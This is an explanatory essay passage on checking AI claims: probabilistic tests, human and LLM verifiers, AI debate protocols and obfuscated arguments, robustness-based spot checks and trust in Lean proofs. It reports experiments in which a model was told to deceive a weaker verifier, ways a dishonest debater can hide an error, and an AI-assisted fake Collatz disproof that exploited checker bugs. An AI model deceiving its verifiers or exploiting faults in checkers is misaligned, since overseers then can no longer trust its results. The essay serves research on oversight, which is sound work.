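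The theorem also has to be written in an error-correcting code. Otherwise, a checker that reads so little would miss a change to one symbol of the statement, and could accept a correct proof of a slightly different theorem. Acceptance shows that the theorem has a proof, but the submitted proof may still contain some errors that a computer could correct.

The prover must also write down the whole proof before the verifier chooses which entries to read. If a program instead supplies entries on request, it can adapt each answer to the earlier questions. Babai and colleagues suggest asking a separate copy of the program one of the same questions, chosen at random. The copy hasn't seen the other questions, so its answer may differ from an adapted one. The verifier repeats this comparison many times.

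These methods need a proof or computation that is already completely formal, so they can't check a 300-page paper written in ordinary mathematical prose. They also add little when an ordinary computer can check the whole formal proof in a few minutes. They are most useful for computations that are too long for the verifier to repeat.

### A person as the verifier

People get tired, and they make mistakes even with a good test. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, by Baotong Zhang, Dean Foster and João Sedoc (September 2026), works out what guarantee remains when the verifier is a person and the prover is a language model that sometimes gives unusable answers.

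The person starts with a fixed claim and asks the model for the details needed to run a check. If a check fails, the person rejects the claim. Each passed check adds evidence, and the person accepts the claim when the evidence reaches a threshold they chose beforehand. They can also ask for explanations, but these don't count as evidence. If the rounds run out before then, the person rejects the claim.

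The evidence from a passed check depends on both the test and the person running it. Suppose a false claim passes a correctly performed round of Freivalds' test with probability 1/2, and the person performs each round correctly at least 95% of the time. In each round, they catch a false claim with probability at least 0.95 × 0.5, or 0.475, so it passes with probability at most 0.525. The evidence starts at 1, and each pass multiplies it by 1/0.525, or about 1.9. Limiting false acceptance to 1% requires evidence of at least 100. Seven passes bring it to about 91 and an eighth to about 173, so the person needs eight rounds.

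The first theorem shows that the probability of ever accepting a false claim is at most the chosen limit, whatever the prover does. The evidence is like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets that the claim is true. If the claim is false, the odds are fair at best, so the gambler has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 dollars. The bound holds even when the rounds influence each other and the prover adapts its answers to the questions.

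The second theorem concerns true claims, which always survive a round if the model answers adequately and the person makes no mistake. The probability that a true claim is accepted is therefore at least the product of the probabilities of these two events over all rounds. The table assumes that the model always answers adequately and that the limit on false acceptance is 1%.

| Chance of a slip in each check | Rounds needed | Highest chance of accepting a false claim | Lowest chance of accepting a true claim |
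|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7 | 0.8% | 100% |
| 2% | 7 | 0.9% | 87% |
| 5% | 8 | 0.6% | 66% |
| 10% | 8 | 0.8% | 43% |

Small slips hardly affect the protection against false claims, but they make it much more likely that the person rejects a true one. At a 2% slip rate, adding an eighth round would lower the chance of accepting a true claim to 85%. If the model also failed to answer adequately 2% of the time, the chance after seven rounds would be 75%.

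Much of this loss comes from the rule that one failed check ends the review. Suppose the person repeats any failed calculation with the same random numbers, and counts the round as passed if the second attempt succeeds. If slips are independent and happen in 2% of calculations, a false claim passes a round with probability at most 0.52, so eight rounds keep false acceptance below 1%. A true claim fails a round only if the person slips on both attempts, so it passes all eight rounds 99.7% of the time. The improvement would be smaller if the person tended to misread the same digit twice.

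### Fatigue

A longer review is more likely to reject a true claim, because each round is another chance to make a mistake and a person with limited energy can put less effort into each one. A review must therefore be long enough to limit false acceptance but short enough to give true claims a good chance of acceptance. Sometimes no length does both. With a 5% slip rate, for example, keeping false acceptance below 1% takes eight rounds, but giving a true claim at least an 80% chance of acceptance requires four or fewer.

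Zhang, Foster and Sedoc compare one large check with several small ones for the product of two 20-by-20 matrices. In their model, a person who multiplies the matrices directly is right 93.8% of the time, so a false product could pass 6.2% of the time, above their 5% limit. For the same total effort, five rounds of Freivalds' test give a 3.3% chance of accepting a false product and at least a 91% chance of accepting a true one. Four rounds would not meet the 5% limit, and six would reject too many true products. These figures depend on assumptions about how tiring each task is. If direct multiplication were half as demanding as assumed, it would also meet both targets.

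Their scheduling example shows when small checks don't help. A schedule with ten sessions has 100 requirements, such as that two talks by the same speaker don't overlap. If a person tests one random requirement per check and makes a mistake on 10% of checks, the schedule must pass 332 checks to keep the chance of false acceptance below 5%. Even a correct schedule would have almost no chance of passing that many. Going through all 100 requirements once, carefully, would be quicker and much more informative.

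People can follow up anything that looks suspicious without losing the guarantee if they reserve a fixed share of the rounds for random checks and make sure that the model can't tell which questions are random. Each passed check is then weaker evidence. In the scheduling example, reserving a fifth of the rounds for random checks raises the number of rounds needed from 332 to 1,663.

The hardest figure to obtain is how often the person makes a mistake. The rate has to hold for every answer the model might give, including accurate answers worded in a way that makes mistakes more likely, and an average from a study of volunteers doesn't establish that. Related experiments aren't encouraging either. In 2020 work by Saunders and others, cited by Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges found some of the flaws, but their judgments of individual steps varied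 widely and their combined verdict was unreliable.

### Simulations without people

The paper's simulations use a second language model in place of the human verifier. Most of the data come from *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026). One model defended its answer to a difficult multiple-choice question, and another questioned it, then accepted or rejected the answer. If the questioning works, answers that the second model accepts without revision should be right more often than the rest.

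Accepted answers were clearly more likely to be right than the others for two of three pairs of models on 198 graduate-level science questions. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 defending and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 questioning, the accepted answers were right 93.5% of the time and the others 51.1%. On 513 harder questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers and 25% of its right ones, although the difference could be due to luck. A pair of stronger models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, accepted 74% of right answers and 37% of wrong ones on the same questions. The verifier probably has to know enough about a subject to ask useful questions.

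Zhang, Foster and Sedoc also told Sonnet to defend an answer it knew to be wrong. Haiku, the verifier, accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 cases. When they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and that Sonnet's defence should be convincing, Haiku accepted it in 18 (9%). Other instructions might deceive Haiku more often, so 9% isn't an upper limit on false acceptance.

These experiments don't test the two theorems, because Haiku chose its own questions, carried out no prescribed checks and had no threshold for accepting. *Trust but Verify* states that the formal guarantees don't carry over to language models, which can miss a flaw or reject a sound argument. The experiments also can't show how often people make mistakes when checking, how quickly they tire, or whether small checks are easier for them than large ones. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc propose a study with human participants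 that would compare one large check with a series of small ones, with and without conversation.

### Whether passing a random test counts as knowing

If a matrix product passes 20 rounds of Freivalds' test, there is strong evidence that it is correct, but no proof. In 1997 the philosopher Don Fallis argued in the *Journal of Philosophy* that mathematicians have no good reason to reject such evidence if their aim is to find truths and avoid errors.

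Fallis (2002), in *What Do Mathematicians Want?*, makes the case for checks with a known error rate using Michael Rabin's test for prime numbers. If a number isn't prime, more than three-quarters of the smaller numbers are witnesses, meaning that a quick calculation with any one of them shows that the number isn't prime. Someone who picks 15 smaller numbers at random and finds no witness can conclude that the number is prime, with less than a one in a billion chance of being misled by bad luck. Mathematicians don't accept this as proof, but they do accept trial division, which means dividing the number by everything up to its square root. For a 40-digit number, this takes about 10²⁰ divisions, and a mistake somewhere among them is much more likely than one in a billion.

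Fallis adds that published proofs also contain errors, and that mathematicians took eleven years to find the one in Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem. In the mailing-list message *more on probabilistic proofs*, Fallis was inclined to think that the *Annals of Mathematics* should publish results that rest on probabilistic proofs.

Hamami's *Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge* objects that if Rabin's test gave knowledge that a number is prime, people would also know things that they don't seem to know. Most philosophers hold that someone with a ticket in a fair million-ticket lottery doesn't know that it will lose, even though it almost certainly will. Someone who knew from Rabin's test that a number is prime could deduce, for each smaller number that nobody has tried, that it isn't a witness. But their only evidence for this would be that the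 opposite is very unlikely, as with the lottery ticket.

A defender of Fallis can reply that a person would believe their ticket was going to lose whether or not it was the winner, whereas Rabin's test would almost certainly have given a different result if the number weren't prime. Hamami accepts that this makes the test better evidence than the lottery, but argues that it doesn't help with the deduced claims about untried numbers, because if one of them were a witness, the person would still believe that it wasn't. This is a serious argument about what counts as knowing, but it gives little reason to avoid relying on the result. Fallis notes that mathematicians are happy to use numbers that pass the test for encryption.

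Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, defends the mathematicians on different grounds. A proof is transferable if an expert can become convinced of its conclusion just by considering the steps, without trusting the author. A published list of 100 numbers that aren't witnesses isn't transferable, because up to a quarter of the numbers below a composite number can fail to be witnesses, and a dishonest author could pick 100 of those. Readers have to trust that the author chose the numbers at random. Agreeing on a public list of random numbers, such as the digits of π, doesn't fully solve this, because an author who is free to choose which number to test could search for one that passes with that list.

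Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, replies that readers don't need the author's random numbers, because they can run the test with their own. Readers of ordinary proofs also fill in steps. If a paper states that 3/10 is less than 4/13, one reader will cross-multiply and another will compare decimals, and nobody says the proof failed to transfer. Easwaran had already considered this reply and argued that a reader who repeats a random test gains new evidence instead of receiving the author's argument.

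Fallis later accepted part of Easwaran's point in *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians*, acknowledging that the earlier articles had considered only the goals of individual mathematicians and that transferability matters to a community whose members want to check each other's work. Easwaran leaves open whether the community should keep insisting on transferability, since accepting tests that others can repeat would let mathematicians establish many more results.

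When a test is easy to repeat, Jackson's reply seems sufficient for someone deciding whether to rely on the result. A reader who doubts a human-AI team's matrix product can repeat the check with new coin tosses and have an answer within seconds. Easwaran's worry is more serious when the team publishes only a statement that its random checks passed. The team may have run them many times and reported the one successful run, and a reader without the matrices can't find out.

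## Claims that rest on human judgement or on data

Freivalds' test and probabilistically checkable proofs work because the whole claim consists of arithmetic or logic, which the verifier can turn into equations. Suppose an AI system reads 10,000 clinical trial reports, judges whether each one describes side effects adequately, and concludes that more than 60% do. The verifier can check the count with these methods but not the judgements behind it, because nobody can write down a formula for what a competent doctor would consider adequate.

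Theorists model a source of answers, such as a doctor's opinion or a database too large to search, as an oracle, which a verifier can ask but not inspect. An oracle is a fixed function that takes a question and returns yes or no, so its answers don't depend on earlier questions. A proof method relativises if its guarantees hold for every possible oracle. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) quote the view of Geoffrey Irving and Simon Marshall, of the UK AI Security Institute, that a result on interactive proofs must relativise to matter for AI safety.

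### Why the guarantees for computation do not carry over

The best-known theorems on interactive proofs, including Shamir's, do not relativise, meaning that they can fail when the computation consults an oracle, such as a doctor's judgement. Their proofs extend a list of values along a polynomial and test the extended list at random places. Each entry in the extension depends on all the original values, so if the list holds 10,000 of the doctor's judgements, checking one extended entry against them would take all 10,000. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, note that the theorems do hold if the verifier can also query an extended version of the oracle. But a doctor can't give an opinion on the extra entries, because they don't correspond to actual reports.

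Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025) showed in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* that no method can fill this gap for all computations. They proved that short proofs are impossible for computations that query an oracle with random answers, even if the verifier only has to resist cheats with limited computing power. Chen and colleagues explain that this is because a result may depend on every answer. For example, if the claim is that the number of adequate reports is odd, one wrong answer reverses the result, and a verifier who asks the doctor about 500 of the 10,000 reports has only a 5% chance of finding that answer.

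A doctor's opinions aren't random, so a verifier might learn to predict them, but its guarantee would then be only as good as its predictions. Researchers have instead looked for ways around the result that treat the doctor's judgement as a black box. Some add a second AI system that argues against the first, and others accept only conclusions that a few wrong answers could not change.

### Debate between two AI systems

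Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the first approach in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making statements, and a human judge picks the winner. Because only one system can win, each gains by exposing the other's errors. The proposal was mainly a training method. Once the systems have learned to give answers they can defend, people can use those answers without holding a debate each time.

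Suppose that 5,900 of the 10,000 reports are adequate, but one AI system, Alice, claims 6,150. The other system, Bob, asks for the count in each half. Alice has to give two numbers that add up to 6,150, such as 3,100 and 3,050, so at least one of them is wrong. Bob picks a wrong one and asks Alice to split that half again. After at most 14 splits, one report is left, and a doctor reads it. If Alice's total had been correct, Alice could have given correct counts at every split, and Bob would have had no wrong count to pick. A single human judgement can settle a claim about all 10,000 reports, even a claim that one report could change, such as whether the count is odd. The impossibility result doesn't apply, because it concerns a single prover.

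Irving, Christiano and Amodei showed that debate can settle any question that a computer can answer with a moderate amount of memory. Interactive proofs with one prover cover the same questions, but the theorem for debate relativises, meaning that it still holds when the computer, the debaters and the judge can all consult the same oracle. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers a debate in which Alice writes down the result of every step of a computation and Bob names a step that doesn't follow. For a computation of about a million steps, the judge reads only 23 bits: 20 to identify the step, one for Alice's result and two for its inputs.

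These theorems allow the debaters unlimited computing power, which real AI systems don't have. A system that had enough computing power to find the right answer might not have enough to defend it. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras addressed this in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). In their protocols, defending a correct answer takes little more work than finding it, and the number of human judgements stays fixed however long the computation is. A person could assess a whole legal contract by judging a few of its sentences. They also proved a theorem that allows for people who answer the same question differently on different occasions, and formalised it in Lean.

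The 2018 proposal depends on the claim that, in a debate, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, honesty is the best strategy. Chen and colleagues doubt that anyone can count on this, because it requires two equally capable systems, at least one of which argues for the truth. Copies of one model may be equally capable, but if both are wrong about what a doctor would consider adequate, neither will challenge the other.

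### Obfuscated arguments

Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran debates with people as both debaters and judges, largely on counterintuitive physics questions. They reported in *Debate Update* that a dishonest debater can often build an argument that contains a fatal error but gives no clue to where it is. They called this the obfuscated argument problem and had no fix for it.

For example, suppose Alice claims that a number is prime when it is really the product of two 1,000-digit primes. She divides the possible values of the smaller factor into 1,000 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these sub-claims is false. Bob can run Rabin's test and learn that the number isn't prime, but neither system knows which range contains the factor. If Bob picks a range at random, he has a one in 1,000 chance of choosing the right one. Here Bob could show the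 judge Rabin's test, but most disputed questions have no such shortcut. The judge then sees a long argument and an opponent who insists that it contains an error, which is also what a dishonest opponent would say about a sound argument.

The 2023 protocols avoid this problem when an AI system can write out the whole argument in steps that a person can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the written-out argument can be far too long to produce, even if the AI system's own reasoning is short. The debaters then have to split the question into parts and explore only some of them, which allows a debater to hide an error.

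*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, proposes a debate in which Bob estimates the probability that each sub-claim is true, instead of having to find the error, and Alice has to show that an estimate is wrong. If Alice can't tell the false sub-claim from the true ones either, Alice can't exploit Bob's ignorance. The method requires that small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion, and its guarantee holds on average over many questions.

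Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, obtained a guarantee for each individual question. Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 published papers support a modelling assumption, and lists 66 as supporting it. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support the assumption, so at least 17 of Alice's 66 don't. Each paper Bob picks at random from the 66 has about a one in four chance of exposing the lie, and the chance that eleven picks all miss is less than 4%. If Alice had listed only 50 papers, one false entry would be enough to reverse the conclusion, and Bob might have to check all 50. Their protocol lets Bob object that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, and Alice then loses.

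The saving grows when each paper's claim needs a debate of its own. With three such levels and 99 sub-claims at each, a full check would cover 970,299 claims at the lowest level. Following one random path has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie, so about 190 attempts give a 95% chance. Li and colleagues proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box. They also showed that honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. One drawback is that Alice also loses when exactly 50 papers really do support the assumption. Li and colleagues find this reasonable, since nobody should put much trust in a conclusion that one debatable judgement could overturn.

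### What human judges do

These theorems assume a judge who answers small questions correctly. In experiments so far, judges have mostly read short debates and decided which side to believe. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment, in which 507 people saw pairs of statements about unfamiliar technologies, one true and one false. Participants chose a statement, read an exchange written by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In a debate, two copies of the model each defended one statement. In a consultancy, used for comparison, a single copy defended one statement, true or false, and answered the participant's questions.

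| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, majority vote of a group | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The changes for a single judge on the debated question and for both kinds of vote were statistically significant, but the other two were not. Group discussion after a debate added nothing. Of the participants who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100, 74% were correct, compared with 61% of all participants.

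A single judge still sided with the false statement 42% of the time. If judges made mistakes independently, a majority of 101 of them would be right about 94% of the time. But judges often share misconceptions, and on a question that misleads most people, a larger panel is more likely to get the wrong answer. In the same study, enlarging panels of AI judges from three to seven produced no significant improvement. When the panel consisted of copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones. The experiment also doesn't show how people would fare against a system that had learned to exploit them, because the debaters only defended assigned statements and were not trained to win.

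Earlier results were mixed. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested two simple ways of helping people evaluate AI answers and found that neither helped overall. Its reanalysis of earlier work that seemed to show a benefit suggests that participants answered the questions they could and otherwise deferred to the model, which does not protect them once the model knows more than they do. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate raised people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9 percentage points, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3 points. Human judges reached 70.1% accuracy with debate, and AI judges that imitated people's backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%.

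Some of the most encouraging results for debate come from experiments where the debaters had information that the judge lacked. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), AI systems argued about a story that only they could read, and human judges were more accurate than AI judges. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) also used hidden texts, and debate helped judges more than consultancy did. Experiments in 2022 with only one or two turns of debate found no significant benefit. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies missing information, and less when a judge has to give up a belief. This would explain why debate did little for most AI judges, which had probably seen the relevant facts in training.

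### One AI system and a conclusion that tolerates errors

Chen and colleagues restrict the claims instead of using the second AI system. They call a computation ε-robust if its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. They argue that this is a natural requirement for human judgement, because people make mistakes and a conclusion that a few mistakes could reverse means little. A team can often make a conclusion more robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer.

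The AI system first fixes the full list of questions and answers so that it can't change them later. It then proves that the reported result follows from the list. This proof needs no human judgement, because the answers are now data and the methods for pure computation apply. Finally, the verifier draws entries at random and asks a person the same questions.

A result is robust if it would not change when up to a fraction ε of the answers in the list were corrected. If such a result follows from the list but is false, more than a fraction ε of the answers must be wrong, so a human who checks a random answer has a probability above ε of catching the AI system in an error. The number of human judgements needed therefore grows with 1/ε and doesn't depend on the length of the list.

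Suppose ε is 1% in the example with 10,000 trial reports. If the result is false, at least 101 answers are wrong. As in the spot check of medical records, 299 random draws keep the chance of missing all of them below 5%. At three minutes per report, the check takes the doctor about 15 hours instead of 500. The table shows how many judgements are enough for other values of ε.

| ε | False acceptance below 5% | Below 1% | Below one in a million |
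|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 | 132 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 1,375 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 13,809 |

The last figure is larger than the 10,000 judgements themselves, so for that task the doctor should simply read everything.

The verifier must know that the conclusion is robust, but this depends on the true answers, which the verifier can't see. For a simple count, requiring a margin is enough. The verifier accepts the claim that more than 6,000 reports are adequate only if the AI system lists at least 6,101. If the true number is 6,000 or fewer, at least 101 answers on the list must be wrong. The rule reduces false acceptances but causes some false rejections, for example when the true count is 6,050. The doctor can save more time by checking only reports listed as adequate, because all the errors that matter are among them. About 180 checks are then enough. Li and colleagues' protocol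 generalises this idea by concentrating checks where a lie would have to be.

Human disagreement is a bigger obstacle. If the doctor misjudges 2% of reports, even a perfect list has only a 0.2% chance of passing 299 checks without a disagreement. The verifier therefore has to tolerate some disagreements, which requires a larger margin. Suppose at least 10% of the answers must be wrong for the conclusion to be false, and the verifier allows up to five disagreements in 100 checks. If the doctor's errors are independent, a perfect list then passes about 98% of the time and a false conclusion about 2% of the time. This works for judgements on which competent people nearly always agree. The researchers in the TASTE study agreed on only an estimated 77% of even the clearest pairs of proposals, and for questions like those it is doubtful that a fixed oracle exists.

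In many tasks, unlike a count, later questions depend on earlier answers, as when an agent decides which report to read next. Chen and colleagues handle this with a protocol that works backwards through the levels of questions and needs more computation as the number of levels grows. A cryptographic version avoids the extra computation but is secure only against provers with limited computing power. If the oracle itself follows a low-degree polynomial, a single question at a random point is enough, because two different low-degree polynomials almost never agree at a random point. This works for databases, which can be converted into this form, but not for human judgement.

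The protocol by Guan and colleagues is faster because the verifier runs the AI system and can rewind it. After each question, the verifier returns the system to the point at which it had fixed its answers, so no reply can depend on an earlier question. In a trial, computations made up to 67 million yes-or-no queries about an image to a simple image classifier, which stood in for the human judge, and the result was the majority vote. The verifier needed a median of only about 76 of these answers for a soundness error of 2⁻⁴⁰, presumably because the votes were very one-sided. With an ε of 1%, it would need about 2,760. For the largest computations, producing the proof took about 60 times as long as the computation itself. The guarantee fails if the AI system can store notes somewhere that the verifier doesn't rewind.

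### Claims about a whole population

A conclusion can also rest on data that the verifier can only sample. Suppose an AI system analyses DNA from a lake and concludes that about a million species of bacteria live there. The conclusion could be wrong even if every record is accurate, so checking the records isn't enough to verify it. The verifier can also collect bacteria from the lake, but a small sample will miss most of the rare species.

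Verifiers can often check claims about data without help. A random sample of about 1,070 people is enough to estimate a percentage to within three points, however large the population is. The number of species in a population of bacteria is much harder to estimate. According to *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (2026), estimating the number of categories, their diversity or their distance from an even spread takes a sample nearly as large as N, the number of possible categories. Tal Herman and Guy Rothblum showed in 2022 that a verifier who can question an untrusted prover needs a sample of only about √N. For a million possible species, the verifier would need to sample thousands of bacteria instead of about a million, depending on the accuracy required.

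Questions can replace data, as in this use of the secret coin from the test for different networks. Suppose an AI system claims that two lakes contain different mixtures of bacteria. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose a lake, draws one bacterium from it and asks the system which lake it came from. If the mixtures are identical, the system can only guess and is right half the time. If they overlap by half, a system that knows both mixtures can be right 75% of the time. With 100 bacteria and a pass mark of 63 correct answers, the chances of passing a false claim and of failing a true one are each below 1%, however many species there are.

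It takes more data to show that a mixture is perfectly even. Suppose an AI system claims that a lottery machine produces each of a million numbers equally often, when half the numbers never appear. In 100 draws, the verifier will almost certainly see no number twice, whether or not the claim is true. A dishonest system can therefore answer every question as an honest one would if the machine were fair. *Verification of Statistical Properties* (2026) recounts that Alessandro Chiesa and Tom Gur used an argument of this kind in 2018 to prove that the verifier needs at least about √N samples, where N is the number of possible outcomes. With 5,000 draws, the verifier can expect about 12 matching pairs from a fair machine and 25 from the faulty one.

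The early protocols covered only properties that do not depend on the categories' names, such as the number of species. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) notes that Herman and Rothblum later extended the approach to properties that depend on what the categories are, which makes it more useful for machine learning.

Shafi Goldwasser, Guy Rothblum, Jonathan Shafer and Amir Yehudayoff asked whether a verifier can check a rule learned from data with fewer resources than it would take to learn the rule again. Suppose an AI system finds a rule that predicts which patients will return to hospital, and reports that the rule is wrong for 12% of patients. The verifier can test that figure on a few thousand new patients. A claim that no other rule of the same type does much better is harder to check, because it concerns every such rule. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs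 for Learning* (2024) describes the approach of Goldwasser and her colleagues, in which the verifier questions the system that learned the rule and uses much less data than the system did.

All these methods require the verifier's sample to come from the population that the claim describes. The verifier cannot always collect such a sample, for example when the claim is about voters in 2015. If the team that made the claim supplies the sample instead, it can choose records that fit the claim. *Verification of Statistical Properties* studies which claims a verifier could check with a small, fixed number of samples, because it would be more realistic to obtain a handful of records that the team cannot tamper with than to obtain thousands.

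## How far a machine-checked proof can be trusted

A mathematical proof depends on neither data nor opinion, so a computer can check all of it once someone has written it out in full. Unlike spot checks and debates, a program that checks every step of a formal proof has no chance of accepting a false claim, as long as the program itself has no faults. Two cases in 2026 tested that condition. In July the proof checker Lean accepted an invalid disproof of a famous conjecture. In November it accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that is far too long for anyone to read, and its users certified the proof as correct within a day.

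### How Lean checks a proof

People usually write a Lean proof as brief instructions, such as "use induction" or "simplify", which a large piece of software expands into a complete proof in a much more basic language. The kernel checks this proof against Lean's rules. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains that mistakes in the expanding software are harmless because the kernel rejects any invalid proof that results.

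Take the claim that 0 + n = n for every natural number n. Lean defines the natural numbers as an inductive type, which is a collection given by the ways of building its members. Zero is a natural number, and adding one to a natural number k gives another, k + 1. Addition has a rule for each case:

m + 0 = m

m + (k + 1) = (m + k) + 1

The rule for zero settles n + 0 = n at once, but in this claim the zero is on the left. The claim therefore needs a proof by induction, which has two parts:

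1. 0 + 0 = 0, by the rule for zero.
2. If 0 + k = k, then 0 + (k + 1) = (0 + k) + 1 = k + 1, by the rule for k + 1.

Adding one repeatedly reaches every natural number from zero, so these two lines cover infinitely many cases.

In Lean every object has a type. The number 3 has the type "natural number", and the type of a proof is the statement it proves. To check a proof, the kernel works out the type of each piece and compares it with the type required there. Suppose someone submits the same proof for the false claim that 0 + n = n + 1. The part for zero must then prove 0 + 0 = 1. The kernel calculates that 0 + 0 is 0, which is different from 1, and rejects the proof.

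The kernel would treat the two lines the same way whether a professor, a language model or a random text generator had written them. In *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, Kang and Kim (2026) make the general point that when a statistical system proposes proofs and a checker settles each one, an acceptance is correct however the system found the proof. A series of rejections is much less conclusive. Kang and Kim prove that any such system that gives up after a limited number of attempts will give up on infinitely many statements that do have proofs.

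Many proofs also use axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof. Lean has three standard axioms. The first treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. The second, the axiom of choice, supplies a member of any nonempty collection, even when nobody has a rule for picking one. The third lets mathematicians treat related objects as the same object, as they do with the fractions 1/2 and 2/4. The proof that 0 + n = n needs none of them.

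An author can add further axioms, so a reader has to check which ones a proof uses. Someone could "prove" the Riemann hypothesis in one line by adding it as an axiom and citing it, and the kernel would accept the proof. Lean prints the axioms behind any theorem on request, and that list would include the added axiom. The list also shows whether the author left any gaps in the proof.

### What a reader still has to trust

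Lean's reference manual separates honest proofs, whose authors want a valid proof but may make mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the reader. It counts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as malicious. This precaution seems right even if nobody intends harm, because an AI system under pressure to get a proof accepted might find a fault in the checker before it finds a valid proof.

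A success message and a look at the axioms are usually enough to check an honest proof. If the proof might be malicious, the Lean manual recommends a program called comparator. The reader first writes the statement in a separate file. Comparator then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of the computer, because a Lean file can run any code when Lean processes it. It exports the finished proof as plain data, runs one or more checkers on that data outside the sandbox, and confirms that the theorem is the one in the reader's file.

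The reader still relies on Lean's logic being consistent, on comparator and its sandbox working correctly, and on no single fault making all the checkers accept the same invalid proof. The reader also has to interpret the formal statement correctly, which no kernel can check.

A proof requires more trust when it hands work to faster software. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) proves that 23 is the fewest multiplications needed to multiply two 3-by-3 matrices in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. One version of the proof runs a large computation as compiled code, and the kernel accepts the result without checking it. In the paper's toy example of the danger, Lean accepted a proof of a contradiction when an outdated compiled file was left in place. Mathlib, the Lean community's shared library of mathematics, does not accept proofs that rely on compiled code this way. The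 paper repeats about 1% of the computation by another method as a check, and it also gives a second proof that the kernel checks in full.

A kernel without faults has a soundness error of zero. A single fault that a prover can exploit raises it to 1, even if the kernel gives the right verdict on every honest proof. When people wrote the proofs, such a fault hardly mattered, because they would have had to look for it on purpose.

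### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that halves a number if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd. Repeating this from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture, open for nearly a century, is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. It had no open gaps, and it was accepted by both Lean's kernel and nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language. But *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that the disproof had nothing to do with the Collatz procedure and instead exploited a fault in how the kernel handled certain complicated inductive types.

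On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the problem in Lean to a short proof of False, Lean's name for a statement that should have no proof. Every statement follows from False, so the same method could have "proved" that 1 = 2 or that the Collatz conjecture is true. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan reported the problem. Joachim Breitner reviewed the fix, and new versions of Lean followed.

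The disproof relied on two unrelated faults. Lean's kernel failed to check one part of a definition. The version of nanoda that accepted the disproof checked that part but lacked a different check. Jeremy Chen had already reported nanoda's fault, and it was fixed about a week before Gopinathan's report, so only a slightly outdated copy accepted the disproof.

Two separately written checkers would hardly ever fail on the same honest proof. But this proof contained an expression that the old version of nanoda would accept, in exactly the place that Lean's kernel ignored. Multiplying the failure rates of two checkers is valid only if nobody has selected the error for getting past both. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner suggests a simpler explanation, that models strong enough to find such faults had only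 just become available.

De Moura, who created Lean, attributes the case to a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic. He concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the false proof needed separate faults in both programs, but that users must keep both up to date. Kumar's proof sent its definition straight to the kernel, bypassing the outer software that would have caught the problem, and some people proposed closing that route. De Moura rejects this because an attacker could also write Lean's files directly, so the kernel must be able to reject bad proofs on its own.

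### Too much in the kernel

*Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) draws a harsher conclusion, criticizing Lean's design. Paulson developed Isabelle, another proof checker, and acknowledges that it has had faults too. Some systems start from a handful of principles, and their developers derive inductive types and recursive functions from these, which Paulson compares to breaking rocks. A mistake in that work cannot produce a contradiction, because the kernel checks the derivation like any other proof. Lean's kernel has inductive types built in, and the fault was in that part of it. For people who care most about soundness, Paulson recommends the smaller systems HOL Light and HOL4, or Candle, a version of HOL Light that comes with a proof of its own correctness.

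Paulson also doubts the value of storing complete proofs for other programs to recheck, knowing of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Paulson compared the practice to towing a spare car that then breaks down as well.

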